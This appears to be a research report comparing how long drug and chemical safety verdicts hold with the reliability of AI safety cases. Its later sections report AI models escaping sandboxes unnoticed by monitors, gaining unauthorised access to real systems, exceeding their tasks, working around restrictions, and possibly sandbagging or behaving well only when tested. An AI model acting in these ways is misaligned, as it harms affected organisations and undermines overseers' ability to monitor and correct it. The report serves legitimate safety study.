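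Some delay is reasonable, because a single death may have nothing to do with the drug. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest suspending sales while investigators look for further cases. Natalizumab, for example, left the market after reports of deaths and later returned with safeguards. A suspension can harm patients who have no good alternative, so the case for it is strongest when other treatments exist.

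The European Union publishes dates that show how long regulators take to act on an industrial chemical after recognising its hazard. *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* finds an average of seven years between the EU's identification of a "substance of very high concern" and its phase-out. The average was 6.5 years for substances identified in 2008–2010 and 7.7 for those identified in 2011–2013. Incomplete follow-up cannot explain the increase, because it would have made the later figure shorter.

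Rolf Halden of Arizona State University reached a longer estimate by tracking scientific publications on 12 pollutants, including DDT and microplastics. Harth (2014), in *New study charts the fate of chemicals affecting health and the environment*, reports that concern took 14.1 years on average, plus or minus 3.6, to rise from obscurity to its peak. Halden treats the peak as roughly the time of appropriate action, but publication counts are a poor way to date regulation. The European Environment Agency found that 40% of all articles published since 1899 on seven well-known hazards, including asbestos and PCBs, dated from 2000–2009, by which time governments had restricted most of the seven.

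Courts can add to the delay. ProPublica recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing the asbestos ban it announced in 1989. Companies sued, and in 1991 a federal court ruled against the agency. The law then required the agency to choose the regulation "least burdensome" to companies. The evidence of harm was already decades old, so more research would probably have made little difference.

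### Why some delays are longer than others

The European Environment Agency lists seven barriers to earlier action, including corporate opposition, short-term politics and disagreement over how much proof a policy needs. The list is plausible, but it is based on selected failures, with few quick successes for comparison. The evidence for some individual causes is better.

Long latency clearly delays the discovery of harm. The European Environment Agency dates the identification of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, to 1906–1929. Scientists identified lung cancer as an effect of asbestos in 1955 and mesothelioma in 1960. The cancers take decades to appear, so the early evidence could show only part of the harm. The agency notes that lead, tobacco and PCBs also proved harmful in more ways, and at lower doses, than scientists first recognised.

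Verdicts also tend to last longer when doctors have difficulty connecting a harm with a product. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of 5.5 years from launch to the first report of heart damage, but 15 years to the first report of drug abuse. The two problems were concentrated in different classes of drugs, so the type of harm may not explain the whole gap.

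Industry control of research can hide evidence of harm. *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2026) argues that producers supply most of the early safety studies because they need them for approval. Independent researchers tend to begin studying a chemical after concern has grown. Companies' internal studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that PFAS, chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foams, harmed animals and workers. Public research expanded only after lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny in the early 2000s. The time until the first contrary evidence becomes public therefore includes any years when only the manufacturer had it.

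Earlier independent studies would help, but someone would have to pay for them before any sign of trouble appeared. Since 2021, EU rules have required companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of the studies they plan for regulatory applications, which makes it harder to leave out unwelcome results. Coria and colleagues say there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether this has made applications more complete.

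Economic interests appear to affect which hazards regulators take up. *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation of substances* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2022) compared chemicals on the EU's list of substances of very high concern with about 15,000 other registered chemicals. Greater toxicity and more published research raised the odds of listing. But other things being equal, the odds were 520 times lower for a chemical that every country in the European Economic Area produced or imported than for one that no country there did.

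That ratio compares the two ends of the scale, so it exaggerates the difference between typical chemicals. Companies may also stop producing a substance because they expect regulators to list it, so low production could be a result of expected listing rather than a cause of listing. Either way, many of the listed chemicals were no longer in European production or never had been, so listing them reduced exposure less than the length of the list suggests.

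Products without a substitute stay in use longer, even after the evidence against them is strong. CFCs are the best comparison, because the same evidence led to different results in different products. American regulators banned most CFC sprays, which had cheaper alternatives, within four years of the 1974 prediction, but industrial countries kept producing CFCs for refrigerators for 22 years. Refrigerators also last longer and meet a more basic need than hairspray, so substitutes were not the only difference. The European Environment Agency argues that the near-monopolies of leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs kept alternatives from developing, because prices did not include the damage these products caused.

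Monitoring affects whether regulators discover a drug's harms and whether they act on them. Onakpoya and colleagues count 63 drugs withdrawn in Africa's 54 countries, compared with 309 in Europe's 50. They cite a WHO finding that only 4% of African countries had moderately developed systems for tracking side effects, and that 39% lacked adequate regulatory capacity. The withdrawal counts are an imperfect comparison because the researchers did not know where each drug had been approved, and some may never have been sold in Africa. But African countries also tended to take longer to withdraw drugs after the first report of harm, even though the evidence was often already available from other countries.

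With good monitoring, a minor warning can serve as an early sign of a serious one. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that new boxed warnings appeared at a rate of 3.4% a year. In most cases the FDA had issued a milder warning about the same problem, a median of 3.6 years earlier. Boxed warnings with no earlier milder warning appeared at a rate of 0.9% a year, so doctors who read the milder warnings for these drugs would have had notice of roughly three in four of the serious ones.

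## AI safety cases and how they have fared since 2024

AI developers have published too few safety verdicts, and too recently, for anyone to calculate a reversal rate. But some developers now present their verdicts as safety cases, so outsiders can check the reasoning without waiting for harm to appear. Reviewers have so far criticised the arguments more than the conclusions. In 2026, several assumptions common in such arguments failed in practice.

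### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe when a company's own staff use it. Its writers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. They support the narrowest claims with evidence, such as test results, then argue why the evidence is good enough and why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

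A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, invalidates one of these steps. It may show that a claim is false, or only that the evidence does not support it, for instance because a test measured the wrong thing.

The 1926 verdict on leaded petrol fits this form fairly well. The claim was that there were no good grounds for a ban, the evidence was the study of working men, and the argument was roughly that harm would appear in these men before it reached the public. The committee acknowledged one defeater, the short period of exposure, but missed another, that lower doses might harm children. If the committee had written out the argument, it might have had to explain why results from working men applied to everyone else, though it would still have lacked the missing evidence.

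### From nuclear power to AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Safety cases suit regulators who set a safety goal and leave companies to argue that they have met it, instead of prescribing every detail of a design.

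AI developers became interested in safety cases around 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic the same year, and two leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since included them in their safety policies.

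Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers traditionally start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system is retired. AI developers have tended to write the case after training, to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence, whereas an AI safety case may rest almost entirely on tests of the finished product.

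The criticism matters because proponents justify AI safety cases partly by the long use of safety cases in other industries. If AI developers drop the methods those industries relied on, the industries' record is weak evidence of how well AI safety cases will work. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

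### Inability, safeguards and good behaviour

Most AI safety cases combine three kinds of argument.

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model lacks the skills needed to cause the harm | It fails tests of those skills | It failed on purpose, or a new version has the skills |
| Safeguards | People or software would stop the model if it tried | Tests of monitoring, isolation and access limits | A gap in the isolation, or behaviour that monitors cannot follow |
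| Good behaviour | The model would not try | It behaves well in tests | It behaves well because it recognises the tests |

An inability argument is usually the easiest to make, because it avoids the question of what a model would do if it could. But it weakens as models improve, so developers expect to rely more on safeguards and on models' good behaviour.

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe, hidden misalignment (pursuing aims the developers did not intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. In the worst case, where a model is misaligned in nearly all situations and nobody knows it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

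### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a new language model, lacked the ability to cause severe harm through "scheming" when used inside the company. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
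2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here means a model's ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness means its understanding of what it is, where it is running and how people oversee it. If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

DeepMind supported the first premise with published work on AI risk and its own analysis of possible threats, such as a model sabotaging code, research or decisions. It supported the second with tests that gave models tasks requiring stealth or situational awareness.

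The second premise holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, but how likely that is depends on whether the abilities are related. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model lacks the necessary stealth and an 80% chance that it lacks the awareness. If these chances are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one ability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98%. But both abilities probably improve as models become more capable in general. If every model with enough stealth also had enough awareness, the probability would be only 90%. The second premise is also of little use if the first is wrong.

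### What the outside reviewers found

In April 2026, six specialists in AI and safety engineering published a review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026). Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its scope, logic and evidence, and listed "defeaters", which are reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. They also worked out for themselves how a model inside the company might cause severe harm, and wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

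The reviewers' criticisms cover all four parts of a safety verdict: the product, its use, the harms considered and the period. DeepMind did not make clear whether the product was the model alone or the model with tools, memory and other software. It also did not say whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. Because it did not define "severe harm", the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

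#### The premise about stealth

DeepMind argued for its first premise by comparing models with human employees. It said that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a misaligned model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to succeed. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, with no worked examples or case studies.

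They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

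Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both events were accidents, so they do not show that a person or model under oversight could plan such harm. But they still weaken the premise, because a misaligned model might need to get only one bad change approved and would not have to hide for long.

The comparison with employees has other problems. AI models work faster than people and can produce more output than anyone can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers also tend to trust automated systems too much, or to ignore alerts after seeing too many.

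#### What the tests showed

The reviewers then asked how strongly the test results supported the second premise. The answer depends on how often a model that has the dangerous skill would still fail the tests. If C is the claim that the model lacks the skill and E is the failed tests, then

odds of C after the tests = odds of C before the tests × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model lacks the skill, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the skill would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises their confidence to nearly 99%. If it would fail half the time, confidence rises only to 88%.

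Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers of this kind, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. This is a problem for a case meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, because such a model might have a reason to fail. However, a model would probably need some situational awareness to hide its abilities consistently, and the tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little.

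#### How long the verdict was meant to last

DeepMind's case covered the model's "immediate successors" for four months. The reviewers considered this limit informal because it did not depend on any measurable change in the models.

Barrett and colleagues thought that DeepMind had not justified its safety case, because the case relied on the model lacking abilities that developers were working to build. Situational awareness helps an AI agent complete long tasks without supervision. Stealth depends on planning and creativity, and deception depends on understanding what other people believe. These abilities make a model more useful, so developers have commercial reasons to improve them before the next safety case is ready. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

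An inability argument depends on an AI system lacking a dangerous capability, even as its developer tries to give the next version that capability. Drug companies do not usually try to make next year's pill more dangerous in this way. The 1926 verdict on leaded petrol had a similar weakness, because it depended partly on how little of the fuel people were using while its makers were trying to sell more. The review of DeepMind's safety case appeared about eleven months after the case itself, which covered only four months.

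#### What the review did not show

The review by Barrett and colleagues counts against DeepMind's safety argument but does not reverse the verdict, because it did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. They judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had written it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of developers who write their own safety cases. They had little contact with DeepMind, which might have been able to answer some of their questions. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and wrote that the gaps in the case reflected the state of the whole field.

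Some gaps would be fairly easy to close, such as the missing definition of severe harm. The weak connection between test results and real use would be harder to fix. The reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. Like Feakins and colleagues, they also want evidence about how the developer builds and manages its systems.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

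Anthropic has published a series of risk reports on its Claude models, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope.

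In its next report, in February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and again rated the risk as very low. METR (2026) agreed in May because of evidence that came after the report, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish the verdict, and on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed. Part of the report's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

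By August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in 2025. The August report covered newer and more capable models, so the higher rating does not show that the 2025 verdict was wrong. It would be a reversal only for models that Anthropic had already cleared under that verdict.

#### Agreement based on limited capabilities

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's rating, was that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

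The last point is the most serious, because a method that would give a reassuring result whether or not the system is safe provides little evidence of safety. The early inhalation tests of glass wool had the same weakness, since they also missed the danger of blue asbestos.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusions changed. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

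METR's agreement is little evidence about more capable models, because it depends mostly on what the tested models could not do. It also depends on measuring capabilities, which is becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of mistakes it made on difficult tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

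METR had better access for its next review, on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If so, the low-risk verdict could still be correct, but the warning meant to come before a change in that verdict had failed.

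Outside readers cannot fully check this conclusion. In a related assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

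### OpenAI's adoption of safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It proposed that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

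OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now uses safety cases. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This partly answers the complaint that AI developers write safety cases only after a system is finished. It also responds to risks that, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes, now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A verdict given just before public release would come too late to cover them.

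### Assumptions that failed in 2026

Some assumptions behind AI safety arguments can be checked quickly, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet. Several assumptions failed within months, and developers or testers usually found the problem themselves. Most of these failures disproved a premise but left the published verdict in place.

#### Isolated test environments

Testing a model's hacking skills can be dangerous if the model can reach real computers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four incidents during such tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

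Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's work, and found three incidents. It missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found those in August while preparing material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident from January. The evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

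These incidents disproved the premise that the test environments were isolated. They did not lead Anthropic to reverse a published safety verdict, but they also weaken safety arguments that rely on models behaving well. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

An incident at AISI involved a different premise, the testers' assumption that the model would stay within its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then their standard practice. They were therefore not relying on isolation. In nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

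AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls. The pause restricted the tests, not the model. AISI could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). More than two months after the incident became public, METR agreed with Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.

Newer models behaved better when retested, but it is unclear how reassuring this is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, which could be better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. The same doubt applies to other tests of good behaviour, because it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should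 be transparent*, 2026).

#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's research environments also proved less secure than the company had assumed. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. One reason was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that count as "critical" under OpenAI's safety policy.

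OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The company extended this monitoring and began to isolate risky work more strictly, which required additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

These measures were still incomplete when a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and later moved frontier training off the live internet.

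Neither pause reversed a published verdict, because OpenAI had not published one declaring those training runs safe. It had only assumed they were safe enough to continue. In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after the model worked around restrictions, and then rebuilt the safeguards. This is closer to a reversal as this report defines it, because OpenAI had judged the model safe enough for staff to use and then withdrew it. But the decision was internal, and outsiders can count it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

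#### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. A safeguards argument may therefore depend on the assumption that a model could not carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing some of it down.

That assumption is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are declining. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected in May.

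The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

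AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated, weakly protected environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and AISI excluded the runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this environment, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six.

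In 96% of runs in another test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It is hard to tell from a model's good behavior under those conditions how it would behave elsewhere.

The AISI findings weaken a premise but do not overturn a published verdict. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when harmful behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline for GPT-6 Astra.

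## How long an AI safety case can be relied on

A safety verdict on a drug is usually reversed because people learn something new about an unchanged product. Rofecoxib tablets, for example, were the same in 2004 as in 1999. An AI safety case can also stop applying because the system has changed so much that the case no longer describes it. The drug figures could therefore overstate or understate how long an AI safety case can be relied on.

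### Reasons to expect a shorter life

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI with aircraft software, which stays unchanged after certification. AI developers keep retraining their models, refreshing the data and adding tools, and any of these changes can make earlier test results irrelevant. Suppliers can update models without notice, so a business that builds a product on another company's model may not hear about a change. The risk also depends on the surrounding software, since a model that only answers questions can do much less damage than the same model with the passwords to a company's servers.

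Use of AI also spreads faster. Leaded petrol took three decades to reach its 1956 level of use, but a new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release. Heavy use reveals rare faults sooner but exposes more people to them before anyone can respond.

Drug trials may be too short or too small, but AI tests have a weakness that drug trials lack, which is that the system being tested may recognise the test and act differently in it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that AI systems might change their behaviour to pass evaluations, and at least one recent model usually considers whether it is being tested.

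### How fast capabilities are rising

Rising capability is probably the hardest change to forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

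Dangerous abilities may not be growing seven times as fast. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the jump may be a one-time catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which the loss does not measure. The test sample was also small.

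*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a broader estimate from METR that gives a smaller acceleration. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace doubles, a review interval chosen for a safety case at the old pace would let twice as much progress pass between reviews.

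Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. He found that benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate were 33 times too long for work inside OpenAI and 41 times too long for work inside Google. This suggests that some dangerous abilities may arrive later than the charts imply, but it is less reassuring about attacks that a model can repeat. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures have no consequences, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success.

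### Reasons to expect a longer life

Many AI harms appear much sooner than those of lead or asbestos. A model that breaks into a computer may do so within hours. Its developer also often has a record of every step, whereas there was no record of how much leaded exhaust each child had breathed. After its test incidents, Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases.

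Developers can also withdraw a model quickly if it runs on their own servers. The time from reversal to end of use could be days, compared with 22 years for leaded petrol in the United States. Developers lose this advantage once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then keep a copy. Businesses that depend on a model may also resist losing it, as refrigerator makers resisted losing CFCs.

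When harms are detected quickly, mistaken safety verdicts are reversed sooner. A closely watched technology may therefore have a higher reversal rate than one that gets little scrutiny, and the verdicts that hold up deserve more trust. But some harms will not show up in logs. For instance, if years of relying on AI weakened people's skills, the effect might appear as slowly as the effects of lead exposure, and it would not be visible in any single transcript.

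### Harms that leave no time for case reports

Case reports could end the sale of thalidomide because each case harmed only one family and companies could still withdraw the drug. Learning this way is impossible when the first case of harm may be a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its examples include large cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over a model. AISI also lists irreversible loss of human control as a severe risk. Developers have to act on near misses, tests and calculations before such harms occur, much as American regulators banned most CFC sprays before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

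Withdrawing a model may also come too late even if nothing dramatic has happened. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how a model could weaken a company's safety systems, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much. A later model could then exploit the weakness, which switching off the first model would not fix.

### How often to review a case

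Suppose a developer wants to keep the chance of a reversal before the next review below 5%. If the yearly reversal rate λ is constant, the chance of a reversal within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The longest acceptable interval is therefore

t = −ln(0.95) / λ ≈ 0.051 / λ

If AI safety cases are reversed at 3.7% a year, the rate at which new American drugs receive their first safety action, a safety case can be relied on for about 17 months. At ten times that rate, it can be relied on for about seven weeks.

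| Yearly reversal rate | Where the rate comes from | Longest interval for a 5% chance | Longest interval for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Drug withdrawals | 32 years | 6 years |
| 0.9% | Drug withdrawals and boxed warnings | 5.7 years | 13 months |
| 3.7% | The same, plus safety communications | 17 months | 3 months |
| 37% | Hypothetical, ten times higher | 7 weeks | 10 days |

Readers can also use the table to judge proposed intervals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives two years as an example of how long a case might be valid. The chance of a reversal within two years would be about 7% at the drug rate and 52% at the higher one. A six-month interval would keep the chance below 5% only if the yearly reversal rate were below about 10%.

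Nobody knows how often AI safety verdicts are reversed. If researchers follow a group of verdicts for a combined N years and see no reversals, they can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 37% would take about eight years of combined follow-up, and showing that it is below 3.7% would take about 81, such as 81 models watched for a year each. But models from one developer may share tests and safeguards, so their verdicts could fail together and would provide less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts.

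Developers also replace many models before anyone has had much time to find faults in them. A model retired after eight months adds only eight months of follow-up, and its retirement doesn't show whether the verdict was right. Developers give most of the verdicts themselves and can reverse them privately, so outsiders cannot count every reversal.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate. If the rate rises as models improve, an interval based on past experience will be too long.

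The chance of harm depends on both the chance of reversal and how often a mistaken verdict leads to harm. If the chance of reversal were 5% and one mistaken verdict in 100 led to a disaster before the next review, the chance of disaster in each interval would be about one in 2,000. That may be tolerable for a minor harm, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives one in ten million a year as an example of a limit for events that kill at least 1,000 people. More frequent reviews alone could not reduce the risk that far, so the safety case itself would have to be much stronger.

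### How the type of argument affects its life

An inability argument holds only until the system gains the capability it lacks. How long that takes depends on how far the system is from being dangerous and how fast that distance is shrinking. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take skilled people. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, reports that METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, while newer models suggested a doubling about every 3.5 months.

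Suppose that causing a particular harm requires completing tasks four times as long as current models can manage. Models would reach that length after two doublings, which would take 14 months at the older pace and seven at the newer one. If the current model can already manage tasks twice as long as tests suggest, one of those doublings has already happened.

This margin applies to a developer's next models. A model with fixed weights does not keep doubling its abilities, but users can still find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time capability test result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

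A safeguards argument fails once someone finds a way around the safeguards, so how long it lasts depends partly on how many people are trying. If each serious attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts a month would produce a success about every ten months, and 10,000 a month would produce one about every month. A safety case can therefore fail sooner simply because the model becomes popular. The developer can often fix the gap, which makes the reversal more like adding a warning to a drug than withdrawing it, but a fix comes too late if the first success causes irreversible harm.

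A safety case based on a model's good behaviour may stop being reliable without anyone noticing. If the model learns to recognise tests, it may continue to pass them, but the results will be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them. Repeating the same tests more often would not reveal the problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers may increasingly need evidence from a model's internal workings or its training, but it noted in 2024 that even developers did not understand their models in this way.

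These differences matter when a safety case combines several arguments. The case holds until the last argument fails if each is sufficient on its own, but only until the first fails if all are necessary. Greater capability could also invalidate several arguments at once, for example by giving a model the skills both to cause harm and to avoid monitoring.

### Fixed expiry dates

The simplest rule is to give every safety case an expiry date. Britain's nuclear operators normally reassess their safety cases every ten years, and also review changes to a plant as they make them. The ten-year review covers ageing equipment, operating experience and current safety standards. It can therefore catch a verdict that needs reversing more because standards have changed than because the evidence has, as happened with titanium dioxide in European food.

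Under legislation the EU adopted in 2004, a medicine's marketing authorisation lasts five years, and after one renewal it normally has no further expiry date. Regulators can ask for one more five-year renewal if they have safety concerns. Conditional authorisations, which regulators grant on less complete evidence, last one year at a time. American drug approvals do not expire, although the FDA can withdraw them.

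This schedule only partly fits the drug record. Half of the American withdrawals in Lasser and colleagues' study came within two years of approval, before a five-year renewal would have been due, while many boxed warnings came after more than ten years. Renewal therefore cannot replace continuous monitoring. The yearly renewal of conditional authorisations seems a better model for AI, because how long a verdict stands depends on how strong the evidence is.

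The EU's 2009 pesticide regulation limits a first approval to ten years in most cases and a renewal to fifteen. Substances that regulators hope to replace with safer ones get at most seven years. Companies must apply for renewal at least three years before an approval expires, and most AI models are their developer's best for less time than that.

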